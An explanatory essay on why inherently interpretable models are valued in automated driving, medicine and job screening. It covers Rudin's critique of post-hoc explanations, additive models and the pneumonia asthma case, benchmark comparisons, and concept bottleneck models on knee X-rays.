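# Why inherently interpretable models are valued in automated driving, medicine and job application screening

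## What inherent interpretability is and why it is wanted where stakes are high

A machine learning model is inherently interpretable if a person can read its computation directly, without a second model to explain it. A machine learning model is a program that turns an input, such as an X-ray or a job application, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a ranking, using a calculation that an algorithm has fitted to past examples. Sometimes the calculation is short enough for a person to follow from start to finish, but often it is too long or complex. A deep neural network may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and even its designers cannot tell by inspecting them why an input led to a particular output.

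Many researchers argue that developers should prefer inherently interpretable models where errors can injure people or lead to unfair treatment, as in automated driving, medicine and job application screening. Some add that these models can perform better, but others dispute both claims.

### Basic terms

A model is opaque, or a black box, if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives two causes of opacity. A model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the essay in 2019, and much of the later debate responds to it.

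A post-hoc explanation describes an opaque model's behaviour using a separate method applied after training. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A method called SHAP gives each input a score for its contribution to a prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the result, such as $1,000 less debt for a rejected loan applicant.

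Koike (2026) uses a health check-up as an example in *BAM*. An inherently interpretable model converts each of a patient's measurements, such as blood pressure and body mass index, into a score and adds the scores to get the patient's risk of a disease. The patient can see exactly how much each measurement contributed, because these are the scores the model added. A neural network might predict the same risk without showing these contributions. SHAP could then only estimate them afterwards.

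Readable models for images usually depend on concepts because pixels, unlike an input such as blood pressure, do not have names. A concept is a property with a name in human language, such as "head", "striped" or "rainy", that a model represents somewhere in its computation.

Three families of readable model are common:

- Scorecards and additive formulas give each input a number of points and add the points up.
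- Concept models estimate named concepts from the raw input and use those estimates to compute the answer; in the best-known design, the concept bottleneck model, the answer depends on the concepts alone.
- Case-comparison models measure how closely parts of a new case resemble stored examples, so that a network may classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs.

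The additive family has the simplest mathematics. Its general form is

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

where x₁ to xₘ are the inputs, each f is a curve that converts one input into a score, β₀ is a fixed starting value, and g links the total to the prediction y, for instance a probability. Some versions add terms that depend on two inputs at once. Koike's worked case uses only such paired terms to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. For one passenger the starting value is −0.010 and the three terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total is about −1.92, which converts to a survival chance of roughly 13 percent, and a reader can see that one term settled the matter.

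A model can have this form and still be hard to read. Koike observes that popular additive methods often produce curves too jagged for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. John (2025) points out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that more than one set of curves can give the same predictions, so the curve a doctor inspects may be one of several that fit equally well. John urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. Rudin treats interpretability as a matter of degree that has to be defined separately for each field, and notes that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

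### The argument from high stakes

The case for readable models rests on five premises.

- Errors are grave. Rudin's examples include prisoners who wrongly missed parole and an air-quality model that rated the air "good" during California's 2018 wildfires while people were finding ash on their cars.
- Test data miss rare situations. Developers usually measure accuracy on cases from the same source as the training data, and such a test cannot show what will happen when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment or a car meets something no one filmed.
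- A reader can find wrong reasons before they do harm. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays whose output depended partly on the word "portable" printed on the image. The word indicated the type of machine and had nothing to do with the medical content.
- A reader can correct a decision. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes no account of the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the model would see the gap and allow for it.
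- A person affected can contest the decision. The Reserve Bank of India, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, requires a lender that rejects a loan application to give the main reasons in writing. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act establishes a right to an explanation.

Nobody in the debate disputes that errors are grave. The claims about what readers can do with an interpretable model are less secure, because they depend on someone looking at the model and knowing the field well enough to recognise a bad reason. The readable parts also have to mean what their labels suggest. The X-ray example is weaker support than it first appears, since Rudin writes that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem too.

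There are two arguments against the need for inherently interpretable models where stakes are high. One is that an opaque model is good enough once thorough testing has shown it to be reliable. The other is that developers can keep the opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) criticize what scientists infer from post-hoc explanations, but they accept that a good record of prediction can justify believing a model's next prediction without an account of why it is right. They also argue that a faithful account of a model describes only the model, and that further evidence is needed to show that the disease or market works the same way. This limit applies to inherently interpretable models as much as to models explained post hoc.

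### Rudin's objection to explaining afterwards

Rudin objects that if an explanation agreed with the opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. If it agrees in only 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in one case out of ten. The user cannot tell which cases those are, and so has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

Even an explanation that matches a model's predictions can rely on different inputs. In the United States, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a formula that includes race could imitate a risk score that never used it. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Whether or not she is right about COMPAS, such a mismatch could mislead any inquiry into discrimination, which has to establish which inputs the model used.

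A rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, and a short statement about that decision could be perfectly accurate without describing the whole model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a recipient can learn from such a statement. It starts with all the functions that the model might be, given what an outsider knows about it. Seeing the model's output for one person rules out some of these functions, and seeing the explanation rules out more. The paper calls the explanation informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set than before the explanation, as measured by Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

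Several popular methods fail this test. If the outsider knows only that the model is a smooth function, neither its slope at the applicant's data nor a counterfactual is informative. If the outsider knows only that the model is a decision tree, SHAP values are not informative. The explanations become informative when the developer also guarantees, for example, that the tree is shallow or that the same explanation holds for everyone whose data are close to the applicant's. The proofs cover only explanations of single decisions on tabular data (rows and columns of recorded facts). For these explanations, they support Rudin by showing that an explanation can be true of one applicant and reveal almost nothing about how the model treats the next.

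Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate the model. They note that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that other people rely on those reasons anyway. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an opaque model. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also had saliency maps, and more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must know where the explanation departs from the model.

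That condition is hard to meet, because in the situation Rudin describes, users don't know where the explanation fails. Still, she moves too quickly from "wrong one time in ten" to "cannot be trusted" in the case of a radiologist, who reads many scans and benefits if the explanations help on average. Her argument is stronger for a person contesting a decision, who has only one case and can't tell whether the explanation is right in that case just because such explanations usually are.

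### Schwalbe's three examples

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews methods for finding or building concepts in neural networks. Schwalbe, then at the car-parts supplier Continental, writes that "inherent interpretability is desirable and may even improve model performance" in many applications. Her examples are automated driving and medicine, which are safety-critical, and "job application preprocessing", which has ethical implications.

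She does not define the last phrase. It probably means using software to filter or rank applications before a recruiter reads them. In machine learning, "preprocessing" often means cleaning data before training, but that would be an odd example of a decision with ethical weight.

The evidence in the review supports a narrower claim than the sentence makes. Schwalbe reports that good representations of relevant concepts seem to support a network's final performance, or at least not to reduce it. In a simple test on traffic signs, adding concept outputs did no harm. Concept bottleneck models were competitive with ordinary networks and depended less on misleading backgrounds. All of this evidence comes from image recognition rather than job application screening. Schwalbe also warns that because concepts correlate with one another, a concept score can carry information that its name does not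 express, a problem later work calls leakage.

A readable model is also useful in different ways in the three fields. In driving, it helps by providing evidence before release, because nobody in a moving car has time to study an explanation before the car brakes. Engineers can put this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important measure. If a network represents concepts such as eyes and pedestrians, an assessor can check whether it is consistent with obvious facts, for example that eyes usually belong to something that can move. Still images may not be enough for this check. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that telling a real pedestrian from one in an advertisement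 on a truck may require concepts of movement, which researchers had barely studied.

A doctor needs to check a single decision about one patient, and she usually has information the model lacks. Hatherley and colleagues borrow three questions from the philosopher Maya Krishnan that an opaque model leaves the doctor with: whether she is justified in accepting the output, whether bias or a spurious pattern produced it, and how to settle a disagreement between the model and her own judgement. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues similarly for models that show which biomarkers or vital signs drive a patient's estimated risk, because clinicians can compare those with medical knowledge.

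In hiring, the main requirement is that decisions rest on legitimate reasons. The law forbids discrimination on protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. A model can discriminate even if it is given none of these, because a permitted input, such as a gap in employment, can act as a proxy. High accuracy does not prevent this, since a model that perfectly predicts whom past managers would have hired will repeat their prejudices. The inputs and their weights therefore matter to employers, regulators and applicants however accurate the model is.

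### Four meanings of better performance

"Better performance" can mean higher accuracy on data like the training data, higher accuracy on data that have changed, better decisions by a person and a model together, or fewer faults because people find and repair them. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Most of the dispute has been about accuracy on similar data. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She writes that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts. Her best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida,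 were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

An algorithm found those rules by minimising a sum:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ determines how heavily the algorithm penalizes complexity. If it is 0.01, the algorithm accepts another rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such problems are computationally hard in the worst case, and Rudin concedes that readable models can take more effort to build.

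Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. A finite set of data usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and if those models are numerous and varied enough, at least one is probably simple. She presents this as a conjecture about typical data. The later review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) nevertheless states the accuracy claim more broadly, extends it to computer vision, and concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models "if possible".

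Large comparisons partly support the claim. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets they had selected by hand from 1,053. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss.

| Model, tuned and combined | Type | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | opaque | 1569 |
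| Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model | readable | 1292 |
| Random forest | opaque | 1201 |
| Linear model | readable | 919 |

The additive model beats a long-established opaque method but clearly loses to the best one, a neural network. The neural network's Elo rating is 277 points higher, which means it should win about five comparisons out of six. Elo ignores the size of each win, but the neural network also came closer to the lowest error. On average, the best method for a dataset had an error 14.4 percent lower than the additive model's and 6.4 percent lower than the neural network's.

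The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the data. In Koike's tests, a linear model of diabetes risk scored 0.825 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and an additive model with paired terms scored 0.831. For bicycle rentals, where the effects of the inputs depend strongly on one another, the typical error fell from about 142 for the linear model to 100 for an additive model and 49 for one with paired terms. A hospital or employer therefore cannot rely on results from someone else's dataset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise says that the accuracy claim "must be tested, not assumed". Rudin has proposed two policies that fit this approach. One would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable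 methods are on the same task.

The model that is most accurate on familiar cases may not be the most accurate when the hospital, city or pool of applicants is new. The TabArena ratings exclude such changes by design. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) included tests on shifted data across 216 datasets, but it compared 16 readable methods only with one another. Its results can therefore help a developer choose among readable models but cannot show whether these models withstand change better than opaque ones.

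A model's accuracy alone does not determine how well a person decides with its help. A doctor may ignore a correct output or accept a wrong one. Explanations can improve or worsen these decisions. The radiologists did better with saliency maps, but another study that Hatherley and colleagues cite found that people sometimes decided worse with post-hoc explanations than without them. Readable models also need to be tested with people making the decisions.

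The last meaning concerns what people do with a model over months of work. Rudin took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The large gains came when the team read its models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced, and reprocessed the data. The most accurate predictors at the end were simple models with meaningful inputs. A benchmark such as TabArena cannot measure this kind of gain because it uses each dataset as it stands. However, no second team in the New York project put the same effort into an opaque model, so the project cannot show how much of the improvement came from readability and how much from careful work on the data.

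## A pneumonia risk model whose error could be seen

The standard example of people finding a dangerous fault by reading a model comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe that project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and fit a newer kind of readable model to one of its datasets.

### The asthma rule

The project's researchers wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which saves money and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay. The team planned a clinical trial, and neural networks were the strongest candidates for it. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk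 to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

The team also tried a program that produces if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

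The researchers concluded that the neural networks must contain the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or leaving out the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network might then treat pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing. The team used logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

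### How the additive model computes a risk

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as easy to correct as logistic regression but more accurate. They used an additive model with extra terms for selected pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, and each fᵢⱼ is a pair term, which a reader can inspect as a heat map. The function g turns a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the model adds the separate contributions on that scale. The Explainable Boosting Machine in the TabArena ratings is a widely used model of this type.

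The algorithm first fits the single-input curves, building each from many small decision trees. It then ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and adds the best pairs to the model. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, which form 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model uses ten of them.

Suppose an 86-year-old woman with asthma arrives with pneumonia, fast breathing and raised blood urea. The scores below are illustrative, but the starting value and the score for age are close to those in the paper.

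| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Fast breathing | +0.40 |
| Raised blood urea | +0.45 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| All other terms | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.40 |

The total converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.40), or about 20 percent. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the total rises to −1.00 and the risk to 27 percent. If she instead changes the term so that asthma adds 0.40, the total is −0.60 and the risk is 35 percent. A hospital that admitted only patients with a risk above 25 percent would send this patient home because of the asthma term.

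The pneumonia dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For that task they used 3,956 inputs, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The AUC of each model was as follows.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
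|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison leaves out the neural network from the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues put its AUC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression on these pneumonia data, which would make it about 0.86. The additive model with pairs therefore roughly matched the network that the earlier team had given up. The exact order of the models matters less, because the test set probably contained fewer than 500 deaths, so differences of a few thousandths could be chance.

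### Limits of reading and repair

The new model also gave asthma a negative score, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause for these two, since such patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. The team in the 1990s had not recognised these two problems, although its models were readable too. People can overlook a visible fault, especially if it is less striking than the asthma rule. A statistician who knew no medicine would have had little reason to question any of the three scores.

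Size is another obstacle. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues discuss only the six strongest for each of three patients. A doctor can check one prediction this way, but nobody is likely to check the whole model.

The earlier team might have found the asthma effect without a readable model, by changing the asthma entry in each patient's record and watching the neural network's output. Testing each of the 46 inputs this way would have been quick, but ruling out effects that appear only in certain combinations of inputs would have been much harder. The additive model's advantage here is that only its 56 terms contribute to the score, so its reader has a complete list of what to check.

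Finding the fault did not show how to correct it, however. A hospital deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how likely that person is to die if sent home, but the data record who died after the treatment they received. Deleting the asthma term would assume that asthma makes no difference, although Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatic patients run a much higher risk without hospital care. A doctor can redraw the term to add risk, but she cannot determine from these data whether to add 0.40 or 1.00.

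The same distortion could affect any input that prompts doctors to treat a patient more intensively. If patients with a very high fever received better care than others, for example, the model's fever curve understates how dangerous it would be to send them home. Readers noticed the problem with asthma because it lowered the predicted risk. They would probably miss the problem with fever, because a very high fever still raises the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect.

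Ordinary accuracy tests cannot reveal this kind of fault, because the patients in the test set received the same treatment as those in the training set. The asthma rule makes predictions for the test patients more accurate, so correcting it would probably lower the measured AUC. This is a serious problem for the view that an opaque model is good enough if it is well tested, at least where the testing relies on past records.

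A fault in the data can also inflate a medical model's test results. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey to predict who had ever had a heart attack. Target leakage means using inputs that are consequences of the outcome, which differs from leakage in concept models. Earlier work had included two such inputs, a chest CT scan and a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease. Removing them lowered the AUC of all ten models by about 0.05, and the drop was nearly the same for readable and opaque models. The researchers found the problem by considering when each input arises, which does not require a readable model.

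The heart study also measured the effect of deleting an unwanted term. At the chosen threshold, an Explainable Boosting Machine detected 89.0 percent of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4 percent of women's. Over repeated runs, the average gap was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because age, general health and smoking acted as proxies for sex. The gap fell to 1.0 point when the researchers also adjusted the starting value separately for men and women. The readable model made the proxies easier to see, but an opaque model made of boosted trees achieved a similar gap, 1.1 points, once the researchers gave each sex its own threshold.

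### Why noisy data favour simple models

The pneumonia results fit Rudin's claim that readable models of tabular data need not lose accuracy. She and several co-authors have since tried to explain why this should be common. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, start from the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that do about equally well on a dataset:

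Rashomon set = all f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L is the error rate on the data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin the analyst chooses. If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F whose error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

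*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains the argument geometrically, treating each model as a point in a space where similar models are close together. A large Rashomon set may contain a ball of points. If simple models are spread densely enough through the space, at least one lies inside the ball and is almost as accurate as the best model.

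Semenova and colleagues argue that noise makes the set large. An outcome is noisy if the inputs do not settle it, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
2. A complex model therefore fits more of the accidents in its training data and does worse on new cases.
3. An analyst notices this when checking the model on held-out data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees.
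4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so an even simpler one is likely to be among them.

The first step follows from the variance of the error on a single case, e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and chance reverses 20 percent of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 26 percent and the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. In a sample of 1,000 cases, the typical chance variation in the measured error rate grows from about 0.95 to 1.4 percentage points. Semenova and colleagues prove the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions and report supporting results from 19 datasets.

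This is a good reason to look for a readable model when predicting death, illness or rearrest, which depend heavily on events that aren't in any record. It is a weaker reason elsewhere. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes an exception for outcomes that a complicated function determines without noise. Many image tasks may be closer to that exception, since the picture often leaves little doubt about the answer.

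A large Rashomon set also worsens the problem John raised, because additive models of similar accuracy can have quite different curves, as *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes. In the pneumonia data, one model might put the effect of intensive care into the asthma term, while another might spread it over asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease. A doctor would be less likely to notice the effect in the second model.

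### Additive models against newer rivals

On some noisy medical data, interpretable models predict almost as well as less interpretable ones. After Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two misleading inputs, all ten models had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model, scored 0.8430, the same as the boosted-tree method XGBoost, and even logistic regression scored 0.8405. TabICL scored highest, at 0.8440, but took about 19 minutes to process 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second.

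TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network pretrained on many tables. It makes predictions for a new table by taking the training rows and the new cases as input together, without any further fitting. The best-known model of this kind is TabPFN, whose original version was trained only on artificial tables.

The gap between additive models and boosted trees can also be tiny when averaged over many datasets. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports mean AUCs on 24 real datasets of 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost, both boosted-tree methods, and 0.9080 for the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model.

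The additive model compares less favourably on TabArena, and its position there has worsened since 2025 because its rivals have improved. *TabAbax* (2026) reports ratings from November 2026 for the same 51 datasets. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method for each dataset was.

| Model | Elo, all datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Best method's error lower by |
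|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 | 1845 | 2144 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1411 | 1416 | 1515 | 17.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned and combined | 1254 | 1302 | 1150 | 20.6% |

The overall ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the additive model on about 70 percent of datasets and that TabPFN-3.5 would beat it on about 97 percent. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula for the last column, which is the model's error minus the lowest error, divided by the model's error. From these averages, LightGBM's error appears to be very roughly 4 percent lower than the additive model's, and TabPFN-3.5's roughly 14 percent lower. A 14 percent reduction in error would raise an AUC of 0.85, which is 0.15 short of perfect, to about 0.87.

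The gap is smaller for classification, where the answer is a category such as "died" or "survived", than for regression, where it is a number. Many medical and hiring decisions are classifications, but TabPFN-3.5 is still far ahead on classification. The heart study does not contradict this result, because it covers only one very noisy prediction task and tested older foundation models that newer ones now beat on TabArena.

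The noise argument does not rule out such a gap either, because it depends on analysts dealing with noise by moving to a simpler class of models. Training a model in advance on many other tables may limit the damage from noise without making the model simpler. The claim that readable models lose no accuracy no longer holds as a general statement about tabular data, although it remains plausible for many predictions about people.

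Developers can also use an opaque model to improve a readable one. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied TabPFN to a dataset and used a post-hoc method to find which combinations of inputs mattered most to its predictions. They gave four of those combinations to an Explainable Boosting Machine, then ranked six models by their error on regression datasets. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the improved additive model 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30. These datasets had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten inputs, which may be why the additive model beat boosted trees here but not on TabArena's regression tasks.

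Some evidence suggests that additive models cope better than opaque ones when new cases differ from the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model from smooth curves, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 datasets. For 40 regression datasets, they withheld a region of the data from training, then tested the model on it. The model's accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, the only opaque model they tested this way, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006).

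Their additive model is also harder to read than the one for pneumonia. It starts with terms for every pair of inputs, so the pneumonia data would produce 1,035 pairs to inspect instead of ten, unless training reduced many of them to zero. Koike instead restricted each pair term to a simple bell shape. The resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

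The test by Dimitriadis and colleagues covers only cases where the inputs are unfamiliar but their relation to the outcome stays the same. Sending asthmatic patients home would change that relation, because they would no longer get the intensive care that had protected them. A smooth curve fitted to the old records would still show asthma as protective.

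## Knee X-rays graded through named findings

The pneumonia models started from recorded facts, but a concept bottleneck model must first estimate its named inputs from an image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this design on arthritis in knee X-rays and bird species in photographs in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Researchers had already built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them, which gave the impression that working through concepts reduces accuracy.

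### The knee data

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on a few findings. In the definitions given in *U2-BENCH* (2025), a collection of ultrasound tests for AI models, grade 2 means definite bone spurs and perhaps a narrowed joint space. Grade 3 means several moderate spurs, definite narrowing and some sclerosis, a hardening of the bone next to the joint. Grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and deformity.

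Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists had recorded the grade and had also scored individual findings. The model uses ten of these scores, covering five findings on the inner side of the knee and the same five on the outer side:

- narrowing of the joint space
- bone spurs on the thigh bone
- bone spurs on the shin bone
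- sclerosis of the thigh bone
- sclerosis of the shin bone

The researchers dropped eight other scores, for cysts, calcium deposits in the cartilage and worn-away bone. Each of these findings was absent from at least 95 percent of the training X-rays. The network had too few examples to learn them, and including them made its grades less accurate.

The study that collected the X-rays scored spurs and sclerosis only for people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. The findings then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so they merged those grades and predicted a new grade from 0 to 3. This probably made the task easier than the one radiologists face, because X-ray readers disagree most about early disease, as *ClinNet* (2026) notes.

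### Two networks and three ways to train them

The model has two parts:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The concept encoder g turns the X-ray x into ten numbers, one per finding, and the label predictor f turns those numbers into a predicted grade, ŷ. The image can affect the grade only through the ten numbers, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck".

Such a model is harder to read than an additive one. Its encoder is a deep network that nobody can follow. A doctor can read the ten numbers and change one to see how the grade changes, but she cannot see how the pixels produced the numbers. In the knee model, f is also a neural network, though a small one. In the bird model, f is a weighted sum for each species, which is easier to read.

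Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts.

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the radiologists' findings from the images, and f separately learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' findings. In use, f receives g's estimates, which it never met in training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
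- **Joint:** both parts learn together, and the algorithm minimises one combined error.

The combined error in joint training is

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where i runs over the X-rays and j over the findings. L_Y measures the error in the grade, L_C the error in a finding, yᵢ is the radiologists' grade and cᵢⱼ their score for finding j. The weight λ sets how much the findings matter. Suppose one X-ray has a grade error of 0.20 and finding errors that add up to 3.0. With λ = 1 the total is 3.20, and the algorithm gains most by improving the findings. With λ = 0.01 the total is 0.23, and it gains most by improving the grade, even if the ten numbers drift away from their names. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network that ignores the findings. A very large λ gives the same result as sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose 1 for knees and 0.01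 for birds.

### Accuracy on knees and birds

The bird task has 11,788 photographs, 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black. In the table below, the knee error is the root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

| Model | Knee error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
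| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network with concept training | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On knees, the sequential and joint bottlenecks outperformed the standard network by about 5 percent, which is more than the variation between training runs. The independent bottleneck's results varied too much between runs to show a clear difference. On birds, every bottleneck did worse than the standard network, by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two schemes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines how much of the bird accuracy, if any, comes from the named attributes.

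The network in the last row of the table also learned to predict the findings during training, but it did not have to base its grade on them. Its knee error was 0.425, and the difference from the bottleneck network's 0.418 is within the variation between runs. Most of the gain over the standard network therefore seems to come from the extra labels. The knee result is good evidence that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy, but much weaker evidence that it raises accuracy.

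Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which a bottleneck does help. They assumed that each concept is a linear function of the input plus noise, and that the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. With enough training examples, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of inputs, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the avoidable error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the ratio rises to about 0.5. It never exceeds 1 when there are fewer concepts than inputs, but only because the analysis assumes that the concepts contain everything in the input that bears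 on the answer. The bird attributes may not meet that condition.

On knee X-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. It used fewer X-rays but more labels. A quarter of the training and validation data is about 6,300 X-rays, which carry nearly 69,000 labels because each has ten findings and a grade. The standard network used about 25,000 X-rays with one label each. Koh and colleagues point out that this trade can still be worthwhile in medicine, since a new X-ray may require another procedure on a patient, while a doctor already looking at an image can add a few scores with little extra work. There was no comparable reduction in the data needed for the bird task.

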